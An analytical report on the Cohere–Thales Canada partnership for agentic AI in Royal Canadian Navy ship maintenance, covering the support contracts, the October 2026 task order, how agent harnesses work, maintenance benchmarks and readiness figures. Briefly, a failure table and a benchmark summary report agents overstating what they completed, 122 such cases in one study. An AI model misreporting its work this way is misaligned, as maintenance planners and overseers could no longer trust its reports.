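# The Cohere and Thales Canada partnership on defence AI

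## The agreement and the navy contracts it serves

Cohere and Thales Canada have agreed to use artificial intelligence (AI) in maintaining the Royal Canadian Navy's ships. They announced the partnership on 8 December 2025, on the sidelines of a Montreal meeting of G7 industry and digital ministers (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere signs deal with Thales to use its AI*). Cohere is a Toronto company that makes large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Thales Canada is the Canadian arm of Thales, a Paris-based defence contractor. Thales Canada holds two long contracts to keep navy vessels in working order. In October 2026, the companies announced the partnership's first navy task, under one of those contracts. Amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.

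In-service support is the repair, refit, spare parts, engineering and training that keep a ship usable after delivery. Canada buys it in large bundles, and the Government of Canada's *Repair, refit and maintenance projects*, a public list of such work, describes contracts that often last more than 20 years. *Government of Canada announces long-term investment in the Royal Canadian Navy* (2017), the notice of the first Thales contract from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal purchasing department, lists typical duties. The contractor works out which spare parts the ships need and keeps them available, engineers changes when equipment becomes obsolete, plans training, keeps the ships' data current and, at the end, disposes of the ships. Welders and fitters do part of this, but a great deal of it is planning, ordering and record-keeping, where a language model might plausibly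 help.

### What the companies agreed in December 2025

In its release, Thales called the deal a partnership agreement for AI in naval and maritime in-service support. The companies intend to build agentic AI, meaning software in which a language model plans steps, uses tools such as databases and forms, and acts on the results. Cohere is contributing the language models, while Thales brings its experience of maintaining navy ships and its in-house AI unit, cortAIx. The agreement also provides for joint research and development that extends beyond ship maintenance to future uses of agentic AI in defence.

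The release contains no price, ship's name or delivery date. It refers to projects "slated to launch this year", which is odd for a text published in December, with three weeks of the year left. The companies did not identify the projects.

Jennifer Tumminio, a spokesperson for Thales, told Hemmadi that the company already used AI and other digital technologies in supporting the fleet and planned to add Cohere's agents. In BetaKit's *Cohere announces partnership with Thales Canada amid defence tech push*, she named the product North as an example of the kind of agentic platform Thales would use. Thales also intended to count the deal towards the industrial benefits it owes Canada for winning large defence contracts.

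Cohere has a separate agreement with the submarine maker TKMS about Canada's future submarines. Defence Industry Europe's *TKMS and Cohere agree partnership to develop AI-enabled capabilities* dates that agreement to 13 January 2026.

### The two companies

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019. It sells to businesses and government agencies, and BetaKit says it stresses security to set itself apart from larger American developers. Customers can run its software in a commercial cloud, on their own premises or on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. When the Thales deal became public, Cohere had 450 employees, more than US$200 million in annual recurring revenue and a valuation of US$7 billion ($9.7 billion).

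Those figures are out of date. In September 2026 Cohere signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, noted that regulators still had to approve it. On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the federal government would buy a stake in Cohere for up to $1.6 billion, alongside private investors including the American chipmaker Nvidia, the Canadian telecoms company Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, put the target for the whole funding round at $7 billion and Cohere's valuation at $35.7 billion, about 3.7 times its valuation in December 2025.

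The federal money comes in stages and with conditions. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters and, by 2030, create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. If the investment goes ahead as planned, Ottawa will own part of a company whose software it is also bringing into its navy through Thales. The government would have a financial interest in the partnership appearing successful, which is one reason to want independent evidence of the results.

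Thales Canada says it has worked in the country for more than 50 years. It had over 1,400 employees at the time of the deal, some of them in civil aviation, digital identity and security. The parent group had sales of €22.1 billion in 2025. Thales created its AI unit, cortAIx, in 2024 and says it has more than 800 AI specialists there, working in France, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Canada, where the unit is based in Montreal.

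The partnership with Cohere adds language models and agents to a Thales ship maintenance business that already included some AI. When Thales won its first large navy support contract, in 2017, it promised Canada research and development worth more than $250 million over 35 years, and predictive maintenance was one of the intended subjects. Predictive maintenance means using sensor and repair data to estimate when a part will fail, so that crews can replace it beforehand. Thales' *Delivering Excellence in Naval In-Service Support to Canada* describes a predictive maintenance model as part of the company's present service.

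### AJISS and MWAV

Thales holds both of its navy support contracts in a joint venture with its sister company, Thales Australia. AJISS is named after the ships it was written for, the Arctic and Offshore Patrol Ships and the Joint Support Ships. The patrol ships can break ice, and the support ships will carry supplies for the rest of the fleet. MWAV stands for Minor Warships and Auxiliary Vessels, a mix of small craft.

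| | AJISS | MWAV |
|---|---|---|
| Year of award | 2017 | 2023 |
| First period | 8 years, up to $800 million | 5 years, up to $450 million |
| Maximum length with extensions | 35 years | 19 years |
| Estimated value at maximum length | $5.2 billion | Not stated in the award notice |
| Vessels | 6 patrol ships and 2 support ships | About 100 vessels in 24 classes |

Averaged over their first periods, the two contracts are worth similar amounts, up to $100 million a year for AJISS and up to $90 million for MWAV. But AJISS covers a handful of large, new ships, several of which did not exist when the contract began, while MWAV covers dozens of tugs, diving tenders, barges and training boats.

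Canada began an open competition for the AJISS contract in July 2016. Under the contract, the government states what performance it expects from the vessels, the contractor decides what work will achieve it, and incentive payments are tied to performance measures. Thales must hold competitions among subcontractors for the work, which goes to firms in the Atlantic provinces, Quebec or Ontario for ships delivered in the east, and to firms in the western provinces and territories for ships delivered in the west. Thales says that across both contracts it works with more than 170 Canadian suppliers and with the Fleet Maintenance Facilities, the navy's own repair organisations. Coordinating them is therefore as much a part of its job as repairing ships, and it produces a lot of the routine administrative work that the companies now want to automate.

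From the beginning, the government also wanted the contract to provide an electronic environment in which it and the contractor could exchange maintenance, performance and financial data. In the tender documents, *Arctic Offshore Patrol Ship (AOPS) and Joint Support Ship (JSS) In-Service Support* (2016), Public Works and Government Services Canada asked bidders for a commercial data warehouse and reporting tool that could calculate the performance measures. An AI agent is of little use in maintenance without records it can read, and AJISS obliged Thales to assemble them, although the requirements were not written with language models in mind.

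#### Which vessels the contracts cover now

AJISS formally covers six patrol ships and two support ships, but at the end of 2025 it covered only the patrol ships in practice. The navy received the last of these, HMCS *Robert Hampton Gray*, that year. Both support ships were still under construction. According to the Government of Canada's *2025 year in review*, workers were finishing the outfitting of the first and had assembled most of the structure of the second. Officials had originally expected the first in 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Defence Minister Sajjan highlights landmark collaboration with marine industry* (2017). On its current page about the programme, Thales describes AJISS as covering only the six patrol ships. Two more ships of the patrol type are under construction for the Canadian Coast Guard, but the government does not list them under AJISS.

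The MWAV fleet had approximately 100 vessels at the outset, and the navy can add or remove vessels as its needs change, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Government of Canada awards contract for Minor Warships and Auxiliary Vessels* (2023). The largest are the Kingston-class coastal defence vessels. Others include Orca-class training vessels, research vessels and the range vessels that serve test areas at sea. Thales now gives the total as more than 100. Seventeen of them went into dock for maintenance in 2025. The contract's first five-year period began in July 2023 and runs to the middle of 2028. Thales said when it won the contract that Canada can then extend it one year at a time.

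#### How AJISS outlived its first eight years

An eight-year AJISS contract starting in 2017 would have ended in 2025, but the companies announced a new government order under it in October 2026. The contract must therefore still have been in force, though it is not entirely clear why it continued past 2025.

Under the tender documents, only Canada can extend the contract, which otherwise expires. The documents also describe a start-up phase, which began at the award and was to end once the contractor had shown it was ready to support the first ships. That leaves two explanations. Canada may have exercised an option in 2025, or the eight years of service may have started later than the award, since the government said in 2017 that servicing would begin with the delivery of the first patrol ship, which it then expected in 2018. Eight years from 2018 would run into 2026, and any delay in that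 delivery would make the end date later.

The first explanation seems a little more likely, because the government has consistently described the first period as eight years from a contract it awarded in 2017, but this is a guess. The public list of repair and maintenance projects still gives the 2017 terms, with no extension date or revised value. Work certainly continued, as HMCS *Harry DeWolf*, the first of the patrol ships, went into its first major docking under AJISS during 2025.

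The $5.2 billion figure that people attach to the partnership is an estimate for 35 years of service, most of which Canada has not committed to buying. It is a guide to how large AJISS could become, but it can't be used to judge how much money will go to AI.

### Partnership, subcontract and task order

Reports about the deal use "partnership", "contract" and "task" rather loosely, and the differences decide who owes what to whom.

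A partnership agreement sets out how companies will work together. It may be binding in detail or little more than a statement of intent, and it places no obligation on the navy. A subcontract is narrower. Under it, a company that holds a government contract pays another company to do part of the work but remains answerable to the government for all of it. A task order is a government instruction to the holder of an existing contract to do a specific piece of work on that contract's terms.

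The companies announced a partnership agreement in December 2025. In October 2026, they announced a task order for Thales Canada. Thales presumably pays Cohere under a subcontract. Hemmadi wrote that Cohere had won a contract with Thales, and BetaKit also mentioned a Cohere contract, but the companies' own releases mention only a partnership. The December agreement may have contained payment terms, or Thales and Cohere may have settled them after the navy placed its order.

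Cohere's arrival does not change the navy's position under the contract, because Cohere is a supplier to the joint venture, not a member of it. Under the clause the government drafted for joint ventures in the AJISS tender, every member is liable for performing the entire contract, and any change in membership counts as an assignment of the contract, which has its own rules.

*Cohere Joins Forces with Thales Canada to Advance Defence-Focused AI*, a post by Hu on the website of the law firm Goodmans, wrongly states that Cohere "already has two contracts" with the Royal Canadian Navy and is ensuring the readiness of its patrol ships, support ships and smaller vessels. The two contracts, AJISS and MWAV, belong to Thales, and the government's award notices for both name Thales Canada and Thales Australia. BetaKit's report has nearly the same sentence, with the same quoted phrase about "operational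 readiness", but there Tumminio is speaking for Thales Canada about its own contracts. Somebody probably read "the company" as Cohere.

On the public record, the navy has no contract with Cohere, so the government has no direct rights against the company that makes the AI. If an AI agent orders the wrong part or misfiles a repair, the navy can seek a remedy from the Thales joint venture. What Thales could then recover from Cohere depends on terms the two companies have not published.

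### The task order of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, ten months after the partnership agreement, the companies announced that Thales Canada had received a new task order under AJISS. In their release, which appeared on Thales's site and, as *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*, on WebWire, they described themselves as delivering "the first integration of agentic AI" into the navy's maintenance and support activities.

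The announced work is mostly administrative. AI systems are to automate "selected support functions", coordinate workflows and help with routine activities, under human oversight, so that maintenance and logistics move faster and personnel have time for harder tasks. Ivan Zhang, Cohere's co-founder, said the agents could work in disconnected environments and would leave navy personnel in control. This order is less ambitious than the real-time analysis of complex naval environments he had talked about in December. The release lists predictive maintenance only as something agentic AI "could" support in future, along with knowledge management and operational planning.

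The October order is also narrower than coverage of the original deal might suggest. Hemmadi correctly reported in December that Thales supports more than 100 craft, but nearly all of them fall under the MWAV contract, and the order was placed under AJISS. Unless the navy places a similar order under MWAV, the AI work covers support for six patrol ships and, as they enter service, the two support ships.

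AJISS leaves the contractor to decide how to reach the required performance, so Thales could presumably have brought new software into its own offices without a task order. That the government issued one suggests that it is paying for the work separately, that the agents will work with the navy's own processes and data, or both. The companies' wording fits the second explanation, since they write of integration into the navy's activities and of freeing up personnel. If that is right, the order is better evidence of the navy's interest than the December announcement was, because in December only the two companies had committed themselves to anything.

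The claim that this is a "first" comes from the companies themselves. Their release quotes Zhang and Ian Krepps, the chief executive of Thales Canada, but nobody from the navy or the Department of National Defence, whose only visible contribution is a photograph. *Canadian Navy turns to agentic AI for ship support* (2026), a trade-press report published by Naval Today the same day, follows the release almost word for word, so it does not independently confirm the claim. The claim may well be true, because agentic software is recent and Thales, which runs the support contract for these ships, would know about earlier attempts within AJISS. But Thales would not necessarily know about every experiment in the navy's own repair facilities or under other companies' contracts for frigates and submarines.

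According to the October announcement, the partners "will deliver" the integration. The announcement marks the start of the work, and nobody has yet announced that an agent is in use on a navy maintenance task.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Thales did not share the value of its contract with Cohere when BetaKit covered the deal, and the October release did not fill the gap. The missing information goes well beyond price:

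- **Money.** Neither the value of Cohere's contract nor the value of the task order is public, so there is no way to tell a small trial from a major purchase.
- **Software.** Tumminio mentioned North as an example in December 2025. The October release does not name a product, a language model or a version of either.
- **Timetable.** There is no start date, no delivery date and no indication of whether the navy will test the system before it relies on it.
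- **Measures of success.** The companies expect faster service, better efficiency and readier ships, but they give no starting figures and no targets.
- **Scope.** The "selected" support functions are unnamed. So are the ships, the users and the records that the agents will be able to read or change.
- **Location.** Zhang's remark about disconnected environments leaves open whether the software will run aboard ship, at a naval base or in a Thales office.
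- **Responsibility.** The companies promise human oversight without saying which actions a person must approve, or whether that person will work for Thales or for the navy.

Some of this silence is ordinary. Companies seldom publish the prices they pay their suppliers, and a navy has reasons not to disclose which computer systems hold its maintenance records. The form of the order probably plays a part as well. When Canada put AJISS itself out to tender, it had to issue detailed requirements and answer at least 149 bidders' questions in writing, and those answers are still public. A task order under an existing contract involves no such competition, so it produces no comparable public record. The lack of published measures of success is harder to excuse. AJISS already ties incentive payments to performance measures, so the navy and Thales must have figures for how well the ships' support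 was working before the AI agents were introduced, and they could publish a few of them without revealing prices or secrets.

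## Agentic AI in ship maintenance

Cohere's *Agent Harness*, an explainer from 30 November 2026, describes an AI agent as a model and a harness. The model generates text, which can include a request to use a tool, such as a search of a parts database. The harness is software around the model that checks each request, runs the tool if allowed and returns the result. The model then generates its next request, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the harness stops it.

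Here, a system is agentic if the model's output triggers an action in another system and the model chooses each step based on the results of earlier steps.

### Chatbots, scripts and predictive maintenance

A chatbot answers questions but does not act on the answers. For example, it may search a manual to identify which seal fits a pump, but a person still has to order the seal.

A workflow script acts in an order that a programmer fixed beforehand. It might notify the stores office whenever a defect report has a part number in the right box. If a sailor types the number into the comments instead, the script does nothing, whereas an agent could find it there and notify the office. But the script is cheap and does the same thing every time, and an engineer can read it to see what it will do.

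Predictive maintenance usually relies on a statistical model of sensor readings, which involves no language. An agent could call that model as a tool to get a forecast, then book the repair.

Commercial products mix agents and scripts. A Cohere job posting for the team that builds agents and automations in North, the company's agent platform, describes some workflows as "structured automations", such as routing requests and keeping systems up to date. These are closer to scripts than to agents.

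### Thales's definition and the October task

In a footnote to its December 2025 release, Thales defined agentic AI as systems that can "operate autonomously, reason, and take context-aware actions" towards specific goals. It said that "traditional" AI is limited to predefined tasks, while agentic AI can adapt to new information in real time and support decisions by "proactively recommending or executing courses of action".

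The October 2026 task order does not clearly fit this definition. The "selected support functions" in the companies' release on WebWire sound much like predefined tasks, and a chatbot could provide the promised help with routine activities. Coordinating workflows is the best candidate for an agent if it means working out who has to do what when a part arrives late, although scripts can also coordinate workflows.

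A bigger problem is that "recommending or executing" includes systems that only make suggestions, which ordinary predictive maintenance software already does. A buyer couldn't tell from the footnote whether the software will change the navy's records or only propose changes, and that difference matters most for safety and time saved.

Some of the October work is probably agentic in the stricter sense, with scripts handling the rest. A list of the tools the model can call, showing which ones alter records, would settle the question.

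### How an agent handles a request

The harness sends each request to the model along with operating instructions, relevant information about the task and a description of each available tool. The model has not memorised the navy's manuals or repair records, so it usually has to look something up first.

This lookup is called retrieval. Software splits the documents into short passages beforehand, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the request in the same way and finds the passages closest to it. A reranking model then sorts those by relevance, and the best few go to the language model along with the request. Cohere sells a model for each stage: Parse for reading documents, Embed for producing the lists of numbers and Rerank for sorting the passages. Retrieval is necessary because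 a warship has far more documentation than a language model can take in at once. Cohere's Command A+ can take in 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a few hundred pages.

The next stage is planning. In some systems the model writes out the whole plan before anything happens, while in others it takes one step, looks at the result and then picks the next. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, describe a step-by-step IBM system for chillers, the machines that cool large buildings. At each step the model writes a short computer program, the system runs it, and the output determines what the model does next. A user's request has to specify the equipment, the action wanted and the period of time.

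To use a tool, the model produces a structured request with the tool's name and the necessary details, such as the part number and base for a stock search. The harness can apply permission rules to these requests, so an agent may read the parts catalogue freely but need approval to place an order. North can connect to any tool that supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software, according to Constellation Research's *Cohere North generally available*.

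The harness can also check results and log the agent's actions before a draft goes to a person. BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North* describes a pop-up window that prompts the user to approve certain actions, such as sending an email. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that North can also show how it arrived at a result, including the database query behind a figure. A maintenance planner may find that query more useful than a fluent explanation because they can run it again.

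Agentic AI in ship maintenance depends on good records. *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget* (Kerner, 2026) cites a July 2026 survey in which 68% of enterprises had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent business context within the previous six months. Zhou and Patel found that engineers had written many of the chiller work orders by hand, with jargon, gaps and no standard labels, so the researchers had to create 137 failure and maintenance codes before they could analyse the records properly. Navy repair records are unlikely to be much tidier than those of a data centre.

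### Cohere's North platform and its models

Cohere announced North, the platform Thales gave as an example, in January 2025. It released a second version, North 2, on 5 October 2026, the day before the companies announced the navy task. Nobody has said that the navy will get the new version.

Cohere's *North 2* describes a redesigned harness for longer jobs, shared document libraries, and memory that persists between sessions. Administrators can limit an agent to authorised actions and send critical decisions to a person. Cohere gave Kerner no performance benchmarks for the platform. Paul Teyssier, a Cohere vice-president, said that applications are harder to benchmark than models and that the company was working on data it could share.

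North can run on Cohere's own models or another company's, so a statement that the navy uses North would not show which language model North is running on.

#### Command A+

Cohere's own candidate would be Command A+, released on 20 May 2026 (Cohere, *Introducing Command A+*, 2026). Cohere calls it the last of the Command A family, and the releases Cohere listed from then to the end of September do narrower jobs, such as writing software, reading documents and supporting search. It accepts text and images, works in 48 languages and has an open licence that lets anyone download and run it.

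The model has 218 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 25 billion of them for any one token. This makes it faster, though the chips still have to hold all 218 billion. In the most compressed version, each parameter takes half a byte, so the model fills about 109 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Cohere lists a minimum of two H100s or one of the larger B200s. The uncompressed version would fill about 436 gigabytes and need at least six H100s. Cohere says that compression causes virtually no loss of quality. These minimums cover only the language model, and running the search models and databases or serving many users at once would require more hardware.

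In Cohere's published tests, the model scored much higher than the company's previous reasoning model. On τ²-Bench Telecom, in which an agent uses tools to solve customers' problems at a simulated phone company, the score rose from 37% to 85%. On a set of hard command-line tasks, it rose from 3% to 25%. Cohere also tested how well the model, running in North, could answer questions using information saved in an earlier session. Another language model judged the answers, and the score rose from 39% to 54%. The 54% score is weak for ship repair, where a job can stay open for weeks. A cautious designer would keep the state of each repair in the work order system and have the agent read it again every time.

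#### Where Command A+ stands

According to Cohere's launch announcement, Command A+ scored 37 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave that model, made by the American company Anthropic, a score of 65. The same month, in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, it gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 and the low-cost Muse Ember 36. The comparison is rough because the Cohere figure is six months older and Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, but a 28-point gap is too large for that to explain. Command A+ is well behind the leading models and about level with Muse Ember.

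How much this matters for the navy is less clear. Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder, told BetaKit that the company trains its models on fake companies, with fake emails and internal software, to teach them to be useful inside a business. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026) lists filing expenses and summarising contracts as typical customer requests. Filling in a parts request is closer to these tasks than to the mathematics and science questions on which the leading models do better. On a long job with many dependent steps, though, a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, so the advantage of running a model on two chips in a locked room would have to outweigh the extra mistakes.

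#### Installing it privately

A customer that wants to run Cohere's models on its own premises buys the servers and chips itself. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment* guide, the customer receives a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages holding a model and the software it needs to run. The customer uses the key to download them. For an air-gapped installation, according to another page of Cohere's documentation, staff copy the packages to a software store inside the isolated network and install them from there.

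Corrections and new versions have to come in by the same route. If Cohere fixes a fault in a model, an air-gapped customer still has the faulty version until someone carries the new package across and tests it.

### From a defect report to a scheduled repair

The navy has not published the workflow that the agents will join, so the following example uses an invented fault and plausible steps.

A sailor on an Arctic and Offshore Patrol Ship reports that the number 2 seawater cooling pump is leaking at the shaft and that the leak gets worse at high speed. The ship is due back in Halifax in nine days. The agent has to turn the defect report into a parts request and a repair booking.

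| Step | What the agent does | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies the pump in the ship's equipment register | Picks pump number 1 |
| 2 | Looks up the exact model fitted to this ship | Uses the record of a sister ship with a different pump |
| 3 | Finds the manual's section on shaft leaks | Retrieves an outdated edition |
| 4 | Searches for earlier repairs to the same pump | Misses one filed under another name |
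| 5 | Proposes a likely cause and a repair | Treats a worn shaft as a worn seal |
| 6 | Finds the part number for the new seal | Uses a number that the maker has replaced |
| 7 | Checks the stock in Halifax | Counts a seal already reserved for another ship |
| 8 | Finds a time when the ship and a qualified technician are both free | Overlooks a change to the sailing schedule |
| 9 | Drafts the parts request and the work order | Enters the wrong quantity or priority |
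| 10 | Checks the draft and passes it to a maintenance planner | Reports the job as complete although a lookup failed |

The reason to use an agent is that an intermediate result can change what needs doing. Suppose step 4 shows that a seal on the same pump was replaced five months ago. A script would order another seal, but a good agent would identify five months as too short a life for a seal, go back to the manual, and add a shaft inspection to the work order so that the technician brings the right measuring tools.

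The planner then checks the draft against the manual passage, the earlier repair and the stock record, and approves or corrects it. The agent saves the planner some searching and typing, and perhaps some waiting for parts if the seal would otherwise have been ordered late, but it does not shorten the repair itself.

The navy seems to want this kind of work. Hemmadi reported in 2025 that its plans showed interest in technology for scheduling preventive maintenance and getting the right parts from storage to where crews need them.

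### How errors accumulate

Each step in the table looks easy, and an agent might get each one right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent would get all ten right about 82% of the time (0.98^10). At 99.5% per step, that rises to about 95%. At 98% per step, it would complete a twenty-step job without error about 67% of the time.

Checks and retries improve these figures a lot. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds and *c* the share of errors that a check catches. If the agent tries once more whenever the check catches an error, the chance that the step ends up right is *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*. For ten steps this gives:

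| Accuracy per step | No checks | Checks catch half of errors | Checks catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Adding a decent check to a mediocre agent therefore helps more than cutting the agent's error rate to a quarter. But the formula overstates the benefit of checks, because it assumes that they never reject correct work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that misread an abbreviation once may well misread it the same way again.

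The best checks use information that the agent did not supply. A database can confirm that a part number belongs to a pump on that ship, or that a seal in stock is available for use. Asking the model to reread its own draft is a weaker check, because a model that used the wrong page of the manual will still be relying on that page.

Real errors aren't independent either. If the agent picks the wrong pump in step 1, it may carry out the next eight steps flawlessly for the wrong pump. When errors cluster like this, more than 82% of jobs can be error-free at the same average accuracy per step, but the faulty jobs are worse and harder for the planner to spot because the manual, part number and work order all match.

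Even at 95% accuracy, one draft in twenty contains a mistake, and nobody knows which one. The planner has to check all twenty, so the time saved depends on how much faster checking a draft is than writing one.

### Tests on industrial maintenance

Researchers have begun to measure how well agents do this kind of work, mostly on equipment in buildings and factories. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built one of the most relevant tests, *AssetOpsBench*, at IBM, which also sells maintenance software. Its 141 tasks concern four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre, and its data include 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. Agents have to find sensor data, link faults to symptoms, make forecasts and analyse work orders. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with those of human experts.

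In one task, an agent must forecast how much energy chiller 9 will use in a given week. The chiller's recorded power is zero for the days before because it was off. The correct response is that there isn't enough data for a forecast, so an agent that gives a plausible number fails.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best of the seven models when working step by step, completing 65% of the tasks. When the models had to write a complete plan first, GPT-4.1 fell to 38% and the best result was 46%. For ship repair, this favours a design that reviews each result before continuing, since a plan made before anyone has checked the stock will probably need changing.

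Smaller models did especially badly on work orders, the part of the test closest to what Thales has announced. One with 8 billion parameters handled 18 of 22 tasks on faults and symptoms but only 2 of 36 on work orders, and one with 70 billion handled 7 of 36. Command A+ is newer and larger than both, so their scores are weak evidence of how it would do, but they are a reason not to assume that paperwork is easier for a model than other maintenance tasks.

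Patel and colleagues also searched 881 recorded runs for types of agent failure missing from an existing list. They found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed and 160 in which it recovered poorly from an error. One simple fix was to let the specialised agents ask the coordinating agent for clarification, which raised one model's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

#### The 2026 successors

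Better access to data made a larger difference. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, took 139 of the AssetOpsBench tasks and reorganised the data into a knowledge graph, a database that records which sensors and work orders belong to which machine. The model wrote a database query, with one retry if it failed, and the database did the counting that the model had previously done by reading through files. GPT-4's success rate rose from 65% to 82–83%. The two researchers work for a company that develops such a database, so they had an interest in the result, but the explanation is convincing: language models are good at writing queries and poor at adding up records across hundreds of documents.

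They also wrote fixed rules for the same tasks, without a language model, and these reached 99%. That figure overstates how good the rules are, because the researchers wrote them for this benchmark, and 53 of the 139 answers came from built-in knowledge without any search of the graph. The result still matters for the navy's choice, because if the selected support functions turn out to be few and predictable, well-made scripts may do most of them better than an agent. The language model could then be kept for reports that don't fit the pattern.

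*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the health of machinery such as aircraft engines, gearboxes and batteries. It gave them 99 tasks and 39 tools that run established engineering calculations. The best system completed 80.8% of the tasks. Most failures came from using the right tools in the wrong order or stopping too early, and success fell by 21.3 percentage points when agents had to find the relevant data themselves. In a small comparison on batteries, agents with calculation tools correctly predicted remaining life in all five tasks in each of three runs, while agents that could only retrieve text about the same data succeeded in one of the five. An agent that can search manuals but not run calculations would therefore predict failures poorly.

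| Test | Equipment | Tasks | Best result for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Data-centre cooling | 141 | 65% |
| Mandarapu and Kunkunuru | The same, with reorganised data | 139 | 82–83% |
| Li and colleagues | Engines, gearboxes, batteries and others | 99 | 80.8% |

The three results can't be compared directly, since the tasks and scoring differ. They also likely understate what is possible now, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and the leading models have improved a great deal since. None of the tests included Command A+, naval equipment or a navy's records.

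Results also vary widely between settings. When Patel and colleagues extended their work to other equipment, the agents completed only 26.7% of 15 tasks on a metro train's compressor, but performed almost perfectly on 42 tasks from a system already in commercial use. The second result is the more encouraging precedent for Thales, because developers had fitted that system to a known set of records and questions. That result also means a general benchmark score can't replace a test on the patrol ships' own data. Thales could run one cheaply by giving the agent a few hundred past defect reports and comparing its drafts with what the planners ordered.

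### An AI server aboard ship

Ivan Zhang of Cohere told an event for federal public servants in the summer of 2025 that a customer had looked at installing one of the company's AI servers on a ship, Hemmadi reported. The server would process data from sensors that indicate which parts might need replacing. Zhang said the crew "can now talk to the ship" with no data leaving it. He argued that processing the data on board was more secure than sending it to shore and quicker than waiting for the ship to dock.

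Zhang did not name the customer or say that anyone had installed the server. The story predates the Thales announcement by several months, and its only connection to the October task is the companies' promise that the agents can work in disconnected environments.

The idea combines predictive maintenance models, which would spot problems such as a failing bearing in vibration data, with a language model that would let the crew ask about the results in ordinary words. The battery comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that a ship would need both on board. A language model with only the manuals and a printout of the readings could give a fluent answer that contains a bad forecast.

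The hardware is feasible because two H100 chips fit in a single server, though it needs power, cooling, protection from vibration and somebody who can fix it at sea. A server aboard would be useful on an Arctic patrol ship because satellite links in the far north can be slow or unreliable, and a crew trying to hide the ship's position may not want to transmit at all. Crew members could search the manuals and the ship's repair history at any time, without waiting for an engineer ashore.

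The ship loses access to information that changes on shore. In the pump example, the agent could do the first six steps at sea if the server held current copies of the equipment register, manuals, repair history and parts catalogue. It could not check the current stock in Halifax or the technicians' bookings, so steps 7 and 8 would rely on the data the server last received. If two ships work from the same old stock list, both can reserve the last seal. The server would also have no record of a fault found on a sister ship last week, and it would keep using an outdated manual until someone updated it.

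The ship's agent could prepare a draft, mark the stock and dates as unconfirmed, and hold it until the ship reconnects. A system ashore would then check the draft against current records before anyone ordered a part. The crew would get a diagnosis early but would have to wait for a confirmed repair date.

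## Ship readiness and what could raise it

In their October 2026 release, carried by WebWire, Thales and Cohere promise to "improve ship readiness and availability". Readiness and availability are different, and a ship can lack either for reasons unrelated to paperwork.

### Readiness, availability and seaworthiness

A ship is seaworthy if it can go to sea safely. It is available if it can also do its job, so a patrol ship with a sound hull, working engines and a broken radar may be seaworthy but not available. A ready ship also has a trained crew, fuel and stores, and can leave within the notice period the navy has set. Readiness depends on the mission, so a ship that is ready for a week off Nova Scotia might not be ready for three months in the Arctic.

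Availability is a share of time:

availability = usable time / (usable time + downtime)

Downtime covers repair work and any wait for a part, a dock, a technician or a signature. A ship usable for 200 days of the year has 165 days of downtime and an availability of 55%.

Canada publishes a similar measure called serviceability. The Department of National Defence describes the army's version as the extent to which equipment is "in a mechanical state of readiness to be used". By that description, a shortage of sailors shouldn't lower the navy's figure, but the department has cited crewing problems to explain a low result. The statistics therefore don't cleanly separate broken ships from uncrewed ones. A second measure, which covers all the armed forces, gives the share of force elements that are ready for operations. A force element is a unit that commanders can assign to a mission, such as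 a ship with its crew.

### The navy's latest figures

In the fiscal year ending in March 2026, 53.9% of the Canadian navy's fleet was serviceable, against a target of 60%. That figure comes from a Pentagon fact sheet criticising Canada's defence record. Caputo (2026) reported on the sheet in *Scoop* on 22 November, and the Pentagon published it the next day, according to *Pentagon criticizes Canada's military in new 'fact sheet'* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

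| Fiscal year | Navy's key fleets serviceable | Force elements ready, all services |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 54% | 71% |
| 2022–23 | 51.2% | 61% |
| 2023–24 | 45.7% | 67% |
| 2024–25 | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| 2025–26 | 53.9% | 61% |
| Target | 60% | 90% |

The 2021–22 results come from the Department of National Defence's *Core responsibility 2* and *Ready forces*, those for the next three years from the Department of National Defence (2025), and both 2025–26 results from Caputo.

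The Pentagon very likely took its numbers from the Canadian government. The Department of National Defence's *2025-26 Departmental Results Report* (2026) came out on 6 November, and the fact sheet's 41.9% for the air force and 48% for the army are close to the department's serviceability figures for the year before (42.3% and 51%). Caputo's "operational readiness rate" of 48% for the army is probably the share of its equipment in working order, which would not measure whether its soldiers are trained.

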